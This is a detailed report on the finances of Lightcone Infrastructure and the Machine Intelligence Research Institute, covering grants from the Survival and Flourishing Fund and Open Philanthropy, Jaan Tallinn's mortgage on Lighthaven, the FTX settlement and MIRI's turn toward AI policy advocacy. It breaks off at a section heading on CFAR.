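Lightcone again had less than a month's money in the bank. Habryka asked for at least $2 million to carry on as before. With $1.4 million, Lightcone could survive by mortgaging the building next door. If it raised less and he had no firm promises of more, he expected to shut the organization down, sell Lighthaven and find somewhere for LessWrong's content to go.

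SFF's matching pledge of 12.5 cents per dollar would cover only about $156,000 of the $1.4 million minimum, and other donors would have to give the remaining $1.24 million, approximately. Lightcone was still operating in 2026, when it won further SFF support, so it presumably raised the minimum or found donors willing to promise it.

### SFF's share

Any estimate of SFF's share is rough, especially for the earlier years. Lightcone's money passed through the Center for Applied Rationality until Habryka set up a separate charity, according to *Lightcone Infrastructure*, a page on the charitable funding site Manifund. Habryka wrote in the forum thread *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* that there were no public accounts for 2022 yet and that the figures would eventually appear in the Center's documents. The totals below for 2022 and 2023 add up known awards and omit most small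 gifts. The 2025 total is Lightcone's own figure.

| Year | SFF | Total donations | SFF's share | Largest single source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.0 million | $7.5 million to $8.9 million | 11–13% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 | $2.1 million | $7.3 million | 30% | Open Philanthropy, by a small margin |
| 2025 | $0.33 million to $0.66 million | $3.1 million | 11–21% | Possibly SFF |

The higher total for 2022 assumes that FTX gave $3.4 million. Open Philanthropy's $4.5 million was meant to last two years, so counting all of it in 2022 understates SFF's importance that year. If the money is spread evenly over two years from September 2022, only $750,000 of it falls in 2022. SFF's share then rises to about 27% if FTX gave $2 million, but the Future Fund becomes the largest source, so SFF was not the main funder under either method.

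It is less clear which funder gave more in 2023. If Open Philanthropy's grants are spread evenly, it gave about $2.6 million that year, compared with SFF's $2.1 million. But if the $1 million from SFF's late 2022 round arrived in 2023, and the $410,000 from late 2023 arrived in 2024, SFF gave slightly more, at $2.7 million. It seems fairest to call the two about equal for the year.

SFF made the largest known new awards to Lightcone in 2024, but most of the total was the settlement money. Without it, SFF's recommendations come to $713,500, and Tallinn probably paid only half of the main-round portion. Lightcone may have relied more on Open Philanthropy's earlier grants, which would come to almost $3 million for 2024 if spread evenly over their terms.

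SFF's share of Lightcone's 2025 donations depends on the deduction. SFF recommended $661,000 without conditions, which is 21% of the year's donations, but if the deduction halved that amount, the share would be 11%. It rises to about 19% if Lightcone also received the reduced grant from the 2024 round during this period. SFF may still have been the largest single source, since the public appeal's money came from many people and the largest gift Lightcone named was $150,000. But SFF's money alone could not have paid for even half of LessWrong and Lightcone's other nonprofit projects.

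SFF's position as a funder was much stronger in 2021 than in 2020. It recommended $1.94 million in 2021, more than four times Open Philanthropy's $460,000 grant, even if that grant was made the same year. In 2020, SFF led only if Open Philanthropy made that grant after the year ended. Habryka puts Lightcone's average spending from 2020 to early 2023 at about $2.3 million a year, excluding construction at Lighthaven, so SFF's grants for 2021 would have covered over 80% of an average year's spending.

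From 2019 to 2025, SFF recommended about $9.5 million for Lightcone, including the full matching pledge, while Open Philanthropy awarded $8.2 million. Without the settlement money and the halves that Tallinn was holding back, SFF's total falls to about $6.9 million. Open Philanthropy probably paid for more of Lightcone's work than SFF did, even though it made its last award in 2023.

### The case against funding Lightcone

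On November 2, 2025, six weeks before the second appeal, LessWrong user Samin published *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, later retitled *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*. Samin (2025) argued that Lightcone used its resources in ways many donors would not endorse, that Habryka was hard to trust as a partner, and that running LessWrong should cost much less. The post scored −60, which mostly shows how unpopular it was with people who use and value the site. Habryka replied below the post.

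The first complaint was about Lighthaven's dealings with AI companies. The venue had hosted an event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke, and Habryka had said he would rent it to AI companies for recruiting, perhaps at a higher price. Mikhail Samin knew donors who regretted their gifts after learning this. They had understood Lighthaven to be a place for protecting humanity's future, as its website describes it.

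Habryka replied that the surcharge was the point. He might charge three or four times the usual price or more, possibly enough to cover much of Lightcone's costs for months. He argued that at a high enough price, the company would almost certainly lose more than it gained. This is a reasonable answer for a donor who cares only about the net effect on AI risk, but not for one who objects to hosting these companies at any price. Habryka accepted that the criticism was real for such a person, though he found it "very weird". A venue that has to earn over $3 million a year also has a financial reason to be flexible about which customers it accepts.

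The second complaint was about a private conversation in which Samin told Habryka about another group's plans, hoping the two would cooperate. Samin afterward asked him not to use the information against that group, and Habryka refused to promise this. Samin thought that even people Habryka disliked should be able to confide safely in someone in his position. Habryka said that the request went far beyond confidentiality and should have come before the conversation. He said he had nevertheless treated the information as sensitive and had done nothing with it that he thought Samin would object to. Neither of them identified the group or the plans, so outsiders have little basis for judging who behaved badly.

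Samin guessed that running, moderating and even improving LessWrong with help from volunteers should not take "many hundreds of thousands of dollars". Habryka answered that a skeleton crew would cost at least $300,000 a year, and that anyone skilled enough to run the site for free would be giving up at least $200,000 in income. He also said that most of Lightcone's spending now went to LessWrong, because its other projects came much closer to paying for themselves.

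His last point depends on what counts as spending. Lighthaven accounted for $3.6 million of the roughly $5.3 million Lightcone spent in 2025, so most of the spending was not for the website. But Lighthaven earned nearly all of that back and needed only $400,000 in donations for its 2025 costs, while LessWrong and the other projects needed $1.7 million. Including the postponed mortgage payment, Lighthaven received $1.4 million of the $3.1 million that donors gave.

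Samin seems to be right that the site could stay online for much less than it costs now. Habryka's own minimum is less than a third of the $1 million or more that Lightcone was spending on the site. The rest pays for development and for moderating a growing site. New submissions more than tripled during 2025, and many broke the site's rules on AI-generated writing. Some of the development was optional. A rewrite of the site's underlying code took about eight months of staff time, or roughly $150,000 at the budgeted cost per employee. Habryka reported that the rewrite made the site faster but his staff disagreed about whether to do it.

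Habryka included Samin's criticism in the December appeal, in a collection of outside opinions about Lightcone. Another writer in that collection considered Lightcone a better choice than the average AI safety group but not the best one. He imagined ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth one point, all made 20% better by Lightcone. That would make Lightcone worth two points, while well-chosen policy work might be worth five. He said the numbers were invented, but the argument applies to any donor with a strong view about which work matters most, and supporting a shared website makes more sense for donors without one.

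One donor who had given $100,000 the previous winter decided not to give again. He thought LessWrong was great but had little enthusiasm for Lightcone's publicity work or most conferences. He would have preferred that one or two people maintain the site while the rest of the team did research or built something new. Another critic would gladly have recommended Lighthaven to donors, but he doubted that LessWrong was better than a collection of independent blogs and thought its voting system encouraged groupthink. He wished Lightcone would split into separate organizations so that people could fund the one they believed in.

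## Lighthaven: the mortgage, the FTX settlement and Jaan Tallinn's other roles

Besides funding grants to Lightcone, Tallinn lent it $20 million for Lighthaven, let it pay a year's interest late, and helped it settle with the FTX bankruptcy estate by advancing money against future grants. SFF's table doesn't include the loan, so Lightcone relied on Tallinn more than SFF's share of its donations suggests.

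### The hotel and the loan

Lightcone completed its purchase of the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel, on November 4, 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy. According to the complaint in the FTX estate's later lawsuit, the buyer was a subsidiary called Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, and the lender was Slimrock Investments, a Singapore-registered company. A bank would rarely lend a charity more than the full price of a hotel, but Slimrock lent $20 million, which covered the $16.5 million price and left $3.5 million for renovation.

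In *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd*, a forum user also reported finding Slimrock in Alameda County's records for the property, along with an "assignment of rents", which typically lets a lender collect a property's income if the borrower defaults. The user did not know who was behind the company. During the winter 2024–25 appeal, Habryka referred to "the mortgage from Jaan Tallinn", which links Slimrock to Tallinn.

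Lightcone most likely owns the campus through a subsidiary. Its accounts include the campus under the name Lighthaven LLC, and Habryka has talked about selling it. The complaint also describes a deed of trust in Slimrock's favor, which pledges the property as security for the loan, and a lender doesn't need a pledge on a building it already owns. Habryka once wrote that a company of Tallinn's held "100% of the equity" in Lighthaven, though he added that the details were "a bit messy". Read literally, this would make Tallinn the owner, but Habryka most likely meant that the debt was as large as the property's value.

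Habryka has given two figures for the renovation, about $6 million in the appeal and $7 million to $8 million in a comment below it. The higher figure includes $1.2 million for the building next door, and without that the two roughly agree. Water damage and mold made the work more expensive than he expected. The loan paid for $3.5 million of the total, and most of the last $3 million came from Open Philanthropy and from SFF's grants to Lightcone.

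Habryka guessed that the campus was worth about $20 million as a conference venue, but only about $15 million to a buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel. A sale at $20 million would be just enough to repay the loan, while a sale at $15 million would leave about $5 million unpaid. Tallinn would probably bear that loss unless Lightcone had guaranteed the debt.

Using the higher value, Habryka also estimated that the campus had cost Lightcone $2.5 million so far. He added the $3 million in grants to about $1.5 million in operating losses, then subtracted the $2 million that Lightcone's old offices would have cost over the same period. He thought the project had probably turned out to be worth it, but that nobody would have taken the risk in 2022 without FTX.

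### What the venue earns

Lightcone pays $1 million a year on the $20 million loan. That is 5%, which covers only the interest and does not reduce the debt.

| | 2024 forecast | 2024 result | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs | $0.8 million | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | $2.6 million |
| Interest | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Revenue | $1.0 million | $1.8 million | $2.6 million | $3.2 million |
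| Shortfall | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | none | $0.4 million |

Habryka underestimated both revenue and costs each year. In 2025 the campus earned $600,000 more than it cost to run, before interest. Running costs included about $300,000 in property tax, from which Lightcone has applied for an exemption. A refund would bring the campus close to breaking even for 2025 after interest.

The shortfall also depends on what Lightcone chooses to charge. In 2024 it offered many groups it already knew a price halfway between the extra cost of hosting them and the most they would pay. On average, organizers valued an event at about twice its extra cost. If an event's extra cost was $100,000, for example, the organizer might be willing to pay $200,000, and Lightcone would charge $150,000.

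One commenter suggested charging regular customers nearly the most they would pay while Lightcone was in danger of closing. In the example, that would raise the price by a third. The same increase across all of Lighthaven's 2025 revenue would have brought in about another $1 million, more than twice the shortfall. The real gain would have been smaller, because not every customer had the discount and some would have gone elsewhere. But donations to Lighthaven partly pay for cheaper events for other organizations.

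Lighthaven also depends on a few large customers. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, booked the campus for five months of 2025 and provided about $1.2 million of Lighthaven's revenue, but it was moving its next summer program to its own space. Habryka expected Lighthaven to eventually earn more without MATS, which paid less per day than almost every other program. For 2026, he predicted an increase of only $100,000 to $200,000.

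The payment postponed from November 2024 brought Lightcone's interest for 2025 to $2 million. The campus's surplus covered only $600,000 of this, so almost half of what donors gave Lightcone that year in effect went to its lender as interest.

### What the FTX estate wanted back

PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), a copy of the court docket, dates the FTX estate's lawsuit to May 13, 2024. The defendants included Lightcone, its hotel subsidiary and the Center for Applied Rationality, which had received grants on Lightcone's behalf. The estate sued under a law that lets a bankrupt company recover some of the payments it made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy. Gifts are especially open to recovery because the company got nothing of value in return. A charity may have to repay a gift even if it acted honestly and has already spent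 the money.

The complaint listed payments of almost $5 million between March and October 2022. Of this, $1 million was for a deposit on the hotel, and FTX intended that money as a short loan until the mortgage came through. Another $1.5 million was an October grant for Lightcone's general support. If everything except the deposit was grant money for Lightcone, the Future Fund gave it just under $4 million, about twice the amount on the EA Forum's list.

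The estate alleged that Lightcone had bought the hotel partly with FTX's money. Habryka replied that the deposit was due to be returned to FTX at about the time of the bankruptcy, but that by then his contacts there had gone and the escrow company holding the deposit could not reach the FTX affiliate that had sent it. His account, if correct, answers the claim about the deposit. It is less convincing on whether FTX's money helped fund the campus as a whole, because Lightcone could spend a general support grant on anything, and any work FTX paid for freed up Lightcone's other money for the renovation.

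Some forum readers asked why Lightcone had not returned the grants. Habryka said Lightcone had already spent or committed the money by the time the fraud became clear, and was in debt until about the third quarter of 2023. He had asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused. SFF did not say whether its 2023 grant could go toward a settlement, and the grant was barely enough to pay Lightcone's existing bills.

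Lightcone also left some of the estate's messages unanswered in 2023. Habryka had interviewed several bankruptcy lawyers, who all advised him to wait, but he came to think waiting was a mistake. He considered the law "kind of broken" in its treatment of nonprofits and noted that some judges had called for changes. A commenter thought reform would be difficult. FTX made all its payments to Lightcone within about seven months, so a law that shielded Lightcone would have to protect very recent gifts, which would encourage failing companies to give away money they owed to creditors. The charity had at least done some useful work with the money, whereas FTX's victims had received nothing for it.

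In June 2024 the two sides agreed to give Lightcone more time to respond to the complaint, and by the end of November they had settled. Lightcone returned about half of what FTX had given it and spent another 15% on legal fees. Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, repaid the estate an amount equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Lightcone may have got better terms partly because it had little money for the estate to collect.

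If FTX's grants came to just under $4 million, half would be just under $2 million, so the $1.7 million that Tallinn and Survival and Flourishing Corp supplied probably covered most of the settlement. In effect, Tallinn paid for part of the work that Lightcone had done with FTX's money two years earlier.

### An advance on future grants

The $1.7 million is probably the Initiative Committee's 2024 grant of $1.72 million, although neither SFF nor Lightcone has publicly matched it to a row in SFF's table. The year and the rounded amount match. The repayment terms also fit, because the $1.29 million that Tallinn wants to recover is exactly three quarters of $1.72 million. If the two payments were separate, Lightcone would have received another $1.72 million for general use in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the $200,000 it had in the bank that November. SFF describes the grant as general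 support, but Lightcone could use general support for a settlement.

Habryka said Tallinn set the lower figure because he thought it was fairer after some complicated negotiations. About $430,000 of the $1.72 million was therefore a gift. Tallinn recovers the rest by withholding half of each later SFF recommendation to Lightcone, rather than through cash payments.

Because of this repayment rule, Lightcone could offer its donors only half of the $650,000 matching pledge that SFF lists for 2025, as the December 2025 appeal confirms. A $1,000 donation would bring Lightcone $125 from Tallinn immediately and take another $125 off the advance.

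If the rule also applied to the 2024 main round, and Lightcone collected the whole pledge, the repayments would look like this:

| SFF recommendation | Full amount | Tallinn pays | Tallinn withholds | Total withheld so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 main round | $513,500 | $256,750 | $256,750 | $256,750 |
| 2025 grant | $661,000 | $330,500 | $330,500 | $587,250 |
| 2025 matching pledge | $650,000 | $325,000 | $325,000 | $912,250 |

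That would leave $377,750 to recover, so SFF would have to recommend about another $756,000 before Lightcone received its grants in full. Habryka told donors that reaching the 2025 fundraising target would bring Lightcone "very close" to that point, which fits the table reasonably well. Without the 2024 round, almost half of the advance would still be outstanding.

For Lightcone, an advance on these terms is much safer than a loan. It has no due date, and Tallinn would apparently have nothing to withhold if SFF stopped recommending grants to Lightcone. But Lightcone gets less new money from SFF until it has repaid the advance. Other donors had to cover more of the 2025 budget because Tallinn had paid for a settlement in 2024.

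### One person as donor and lender

Tallinn's different roles gave Lightcone flexibility when it couldn't pay the interest in November 2024. A commercial lender might have started foreclosing on the campus, but Tallinn had reasons to wait. He had supported Lightcone's work for years, and a forced sale could have closed a venue that many of his other grantees used.

The loan may also include a sizable subsidy. Habryka once guessed that Tallinn's investments had earned 10% to 20% a year over the previous 10 to 15 years. At those rates, $20 million would earn $2 million to $4 million a year, while Lightcone pays $1 million. The difference is at least $1 million a year, more than SFF's unconditional grant to Lightcone in 2025. Not all of it should be counted as a donation, because Tallinn's past returns came largely from much riskier investments in technology and cryptocurrency. Habryka himself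 thought that the benefit to Tallinn of diversifying outweighed the lost returns.

Lightcone also pays interest to Tallinn's company. In 2025 it owed $2 million, about three times the $661,000 that SFF recommended for Lightcone without conditions. If Tallinn paid only half of that recommendation, Lightcone paid his company about $1.7 million more than it received from the grant. The delayed payment made 2025 unusual. From 2023 to 2025, the interest totaled about $3 million and SFF's recommendations about $5.2 million, including the advance.

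A donor to Lightcone might reasonably object to paying interest to a man much richer than most donors. Tallinn could reduce or forgive the interest, and Lightcone would then need less from the public. The best reply is that he had no obligation to lend the money, and that renting similar space would also cost money. But anyone comparing Tallinn's generosity with other donors' should count the interest he receives as well as the grants he funds.

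SFF's recusal rules do not address this tie because they apply only to recommenders. Tallinn, who has a far larger financial connection to Lightcone, keeps control of the panel and the final amounts. This makes some sense when the money is his own, because recusal protects a funder from biased advice. But the mortgage is relevant to other donors who see an SFF grant as an independent endorsement of Lightcone, since SFF's main funder also holds that mortgage.

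Tallinn's support would also be harder to replace than Good Ventures' was. When Good Ventures withdrew, Lightcone lost future grants but kept its property. If Tallinn lost interest, or his heirs or creditors took control of the loan, Lightcone could lose its SFF grants and face a less patient lender at the same time. Selling the campus would end the interest payments but, by Habryka's estimates of its value, leave Lightcone with almost no cash.

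## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: reserves, not SFF

Lightcone had less than a month's money in the bank when it made its appeals, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a much older organization, was not close to running out. From 2021 to 2024, MIRI spent more than $21 million, and SFF recommended $54,000 for it. After Open Philanthropy's support ended, MIRI relied mainly on its savings and two cryptocurrency gifts from 2021, not on SFF.

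MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later started LessWrong, co-founded it. For years it mostly wrote and spoke about the dangers of machines smarter than people. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to agent foundations, mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals and reasoning are, in the hope of making advanced AI safe.

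### What Open Philanthropy thought of the research

Open Philanthropy became MIRI's largest funder while doubting much of its work. Before making its first grant, in 2016, it asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and got five. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, the chance that a very distant digit of pi is a 7 seems to be one in ten, even though the digit has only one possible value. The fifth was about how a program could reason reliably about programs like itself.

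Four technical advisers reviewed the work, among them Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. One of its staff members spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plan, and then everyone except the outside reviewers met for a day to compare impressions.

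Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper that its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have produced. The advisers thought the five results together looked like one to three years of work by "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student". They also doubted that solving MIRI's problems would matter much for AI safety. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if AI transformed the world within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. That scenario looks much more likely now than in 2016.

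There are reasons to discount the verdict. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not the work was good, unless they had far more time to discuss it. Open Philanthropy saw no better way to judge the work. It had also asked for a selection that favored newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. The five results may therefore not have included MIRI's best work.

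Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, and admitted that there was a case for any annual figure from nothing to $1.5 million. Christiano, who had thought about these subjects longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers, which made Open Philanthropy less sure of its doubts. It also wanted to recognize MIRI's early work on the value alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI goals that match what people want. Part of the money compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

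Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI often expressed itself in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways" that put mainstream researchers off the subject, and that its staff had very little practical experience with machine learning. It warned that it would probably stop renewing its support in two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research.

### Larger grants from a skeptical funder

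In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as its previous grant, and aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the increase largely to one very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them as a computer does more work. Logical induction had been among the five results of the year before, when MIRI had not yet written it up.

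The reviewer was a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It remained skeptical overall because of its other advisers' views, but it was now more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. It had also made several more AI safety grants since 2016, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

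After that, according to MIRI (2019), a small committee of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers set the grants to some of Open Philanthropy's largest effective altruist grantees, including MIRI, by averaging its members' votes. The committee first awarded MIRI $2,112,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records an addition that November, which raised the total to $2,652,500. In 2020 the committee awarded another $7,703,750.

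In both years Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, so the committee's large grants don't show that it had come to think better of the research. Averaging the members' votes can also hide wide disagreement. If four members vote for $1 million and a fifth votes for $11 million, the grant is $3 million, three times what most of the committee wanted. Open Philanthropy's pages on these grants do not give the individual votes, so outsiders cannot tell whether MIRI had broad support or a few strong advocates.

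MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the rest of the previous one would provide $4.38 million a year, about 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. Most of the new money, $6,243,750, came from Good Ventures, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*. Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was going to provide the other $1.46 million, but Open Philanthropy then ended its partnership with him, and other funders made up the difference.

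The table shows MIRI's general support from Open Philanthropy and SFF, along with the other large gifts MIRI announced. It leaves out $150,000 that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI to help programmers retrain for safety work.

| Year | Open Philanthropy | SFF | Other large sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | | |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | | Anonymous cryptocurrency investor, $1.01 million |
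| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), $600,000 |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | $883,000 | BERI, $300,000; Long-Term Future Fund, $100,000 |
| 2021 | | | The same anonymous investor, $15,592,829; Vitalik Buterin, $4,378,159 |
| 2022 | | | |
| 2023 | | | |
| 2024 | | $54,000 | |
| 2025 | | Matching pledge of $1,607,000 | About 350 donors, $1,802,437 |
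| 2026 | | None in the main round | Dustin Moskovitz, $10 million; another anonymous donor, $2.9 million |

### How the support ended

Open Philanthropy's four general support grants to MIRI totaled $14.6 million. The last, made in February 2020, covered 2020 and 2021. This support ended almost a year before FTX collapsed and about two and a half years before Good Ventures announced that it was dropping some fields, so neither event explains why MIRI lost its largest funder.

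Open Philanthropy seems never to have given a public reason. The likeliest explanation is that by 2022 the case for another grant was weak. MIRI had just received almost $20 million from other donors, and the research that Open Philanthropy had funded was going badly by MIRI's own account. In 2017 MIRI had started new research directions that its leaders found especially promising. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that these had produced less concrete progress than expected, and that MIRI was cutting them back while it looked for better ideas. Open Philanthropy had asked for a stronger case in 2016, and by 2020 MIRI was losing confidence too. Another possibility is that MIRI never applied for a renewal, since it ran no fundraisers in those years and had no urgent need for money.

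### SFF's small early grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $340,000 for MIRI in the first half of 2020. Tallinn paid $280,000 of that, Jed McCaleb $40,000 and SFF's donor-advised fund $20,000. In the second half of the year Tallinn paid another $543,000. The total of $883,000 was about 11% of the $7.7 million MIRI spent in 2020, and Open Philanthropy was providing five times as much.

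Some of Tallinn's money probably reached MIRI through BERI, because he funded its program of grants to organizations. BERI gave MIRI $600,000 in 2019 and $300,000 in 2020; the second grant was half what MIRI had expected. Even if all of the 2020 grant came from Tallinn, it was only about a quarter of what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI that year. MIRI's announcements of large gifts from 2019 to 2021 include none directly from him, though he may have made smaller or private ones.

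SFF's table lists no general support for MIRI from 2021 to 2023. MIRI may not have applied in those years, or the recommenders may have turned it down. The $54,000 listed for 2024 would have paid for three or four days of MIRI's work.

Adding up the table by receiving charity gives a very different picture. The table lists MIRI as the recipient of $1.19 million from 2021 to 2023, but all of it was for AI Impacts, the forecasting project that MIRI housed. In the 2026 main round, MIRI was again the receiving charity, this time for $851,000 meant for AI Impacts and the Eisenstat Research Program, and got nothing for its own work. This may be one reason people believe that SFF took over from Open Philanthropy.

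### The gifts of 2021

MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced the two gifts that sustained it through the next few years. An anonymous investor gave 3,001 units of MKR, a token whose holders help govern the cryptocurrency project MakerDAO. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. The day before the announcement, Buterin unexpectedly donated 1,050 units of ether, Ethereum's currency, worth $4,378,159.

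The investor allowed MIRI to spend up to $2.5 million of the gift each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. MIRI could therefore still draw on the gift long after Open Philanthropy's support had run out.

MIRI spent $5.4 million in 2022, the year it spent least, and expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million in each of 2021 and 2023, so the total for the four years was roughly $22 million to $26 million. Under the investor's limits, the two gifts could supply up to $14.4 million of that, or between 54% and 66%. The rest had to come from earlier savings, the second year of Open Philanthropy's grant, smaller donations and investment returns.

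MIRI planned a fundraiser for the end of 2024, which would have been its first since 2019, but called it off because it expected to finish the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years (MIRI 2024). Most of its reserves were in stocks and bonds, which did well that year, and it had spent less than expected. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI models to check its entries, lists similar net assets of about $16.5 million in 2024, citing MIRI's tax filings. The same page credits Buterin with a gift of about $15 million in 2021, but that gift seems to have come from the anonymous investor.

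### From research to a campaign against superintelligence

In 2023 MIRI began to shift from technical research toward policy and public communication. It had concluded that research, its own and everyone else's, was moving far too slowly to prevent a disaster. In 2024 it closed its agent foundations team. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explains that politicians and the public had become much more willing to discuss the possibility that AI could cause human extinction after the release of ChatGPT. MIRI therefore thought governments might agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people, and made this its first objective. Explaining the danger to a broad audience came second and research third.

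In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI described communication and policy together as its "new top priority". Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the goal was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide.

Most of the readers who replied to Bourgon on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed the change, and one had long hoped for it. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from technical research. Even a supporter wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could do such different work. Others were concerned about tone. One reader praised Bourgon's calm manner on a podcast and hoped he could nudge Yudkowsky toward it, because Yudkowsky's article in *Time* had seemed unprofessional. Open Philanthropy had made a similar complaint about MIRI in 2016,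 and such complaints matter more for an organization whose main job is persuasion.

The largest product of the new strategy was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. It argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and its endorsers included the economist Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. MIRI (2025) reported that the reviews were often polarized and that several members of Congress had found the book valuable, but thought it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence. Producing and promoting the book cost MIRI far more than it earned.

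A second team works on the details of a halt, including ways to monitor the computer chips used to train AI. It has drafted an international agreement and advises officials, mostly in the United States. MIRI still does a little technical research on alignment. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research (mostly on policy), and the rest for running the organization.

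This left MIRI unsure how many of its earlier donors, who had supported mathematics, would also support a political campaign. The new message was simpler and might attract more people, but if MIRI could not raise enough money, it expected to have to scale back its plans drastically.

### The appeal of late 2025

In December 2025, MIRI publicly appealed for $6 million. It expected to end the year with $10 million in reserves after spending about $7.1 million, and it wanted $16 million, enough for two years at its planned 2026 budget. Donors would give $4.4 million of the difference, and SFF's matching pledge would supply the other $1.6 million. Even if the appeal had raised nothing, MIRI could have operated for more than a year.

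MIRI's reserves may have been one obstacle to raising more money, and its secrecy was another. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over the past several years. The commenter understood that MIRI had withheld most of its research because it feared publication would be dangerous, and thought this might be acceptable to large private donors but was a poor way to raise substantial sums from the public.

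The terms of the pledge made the appeal risky. Tallinn would pay one dollar for each dollar MIRI raised by December 31, up to $1,607,000. At SFF's most generous matching rate, MIRI would have needed only about $402,000 from other donors to receive the full amount, but choosing that rate might have lowered SFF's evaluation of MIRI and reduced the pledge.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) shows that the organization nearly lost part of the pledge. Donors had given only $514,853 before December 25. By the end of December 30 the total was about $1.22 million, and MIRI had still not secured $387,000 of the pledge. Donors gave another $582,427 on the last day, bringing the total to $1,802,437 from about 350 people.

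MIRI gives the total with matching funds as $3,409,437. Subtracting the donations leaves exactly $1,607,000, so MIRI earned the entire matching pledge. It had reached 57% of its target, but called this the strongest fundraising result in its history.

It is hard to know how much of the $1.8 million the pledge brought in. MIRI thought many donors had given at the end to secure the match, and the timing fits. But charities often receive a lot in the last week of December because American donors want that year's tax deduction. Some of the 155 returning donors, who gave 62% of the money, would surely have given something without the pledge.

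### How much SFF contributed

The pledge depended heavily on a few people. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the three Freedom Track recommenders directed $1,561,000 of it and the Main Track only $46,000. Two of the six Main Track recommenders were Bourgon and Soares, whom SFF's recusal rule barred from funding their own organization. MIRI received nothing from the simulated evaluator that averages everyone's opinions, although Open Philanthropy's committee, which also worked by averaging, had given it millions. Nearly all of MIRI's money from SFF in 2025 came through the part of the process that favors applicants with a few enthusiastic supporters.

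SFF was probably MIRI's largest single donor in 2025. During the appeal, returning donors gave about $1.1 million in total and new donors about $0.7 million, so no individual can have given as much as SFF. A larger gift earlier in the year is unlikely, because MIRI expected its reserves to fall by about $6 million. But SFF's pledge equaled less than a quarter of MIRI's 2025 spending, which MIRI had already covered, mostly from its reserves.

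SFF has recommended a total of about $2.5 million for MIRI's general support, nearly two thirds of it in the 2025 pledge. Open Philanthropy gave almost six times as much, and the two donors of 2021 gave almost eight times as much. MIRI would very likely have survived without SFF's grants, but it would have had to grow more slowly after 2025 or spend more time fundraising.

Even that effect was short-lived. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the appeal, and soon afterward Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than six times SFF's pledge. That made him MIRI's largest known donor in 2026. His foundation, Good Ventures, had also paid for most of Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to MIRI. The gifts and the appeal together brought in $16.3 million, of which SFF supplied about a tenth. They roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, to around $26 million if the forecast for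 the end of 2025 was right. That would last more than three years at the planned budget.

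## The Center for Applied Rationality and AI Impacts

SFF's money mattered more to two smaller organizations than to MIRI. In 2021, and probably in 2022, SFF was the largest known funder of both the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking, and AI Impacts, a forecasting project that MIRI houses. Both stayed open when SFF's regular grants to them then stopped for at least two years.

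### What CFAR taught

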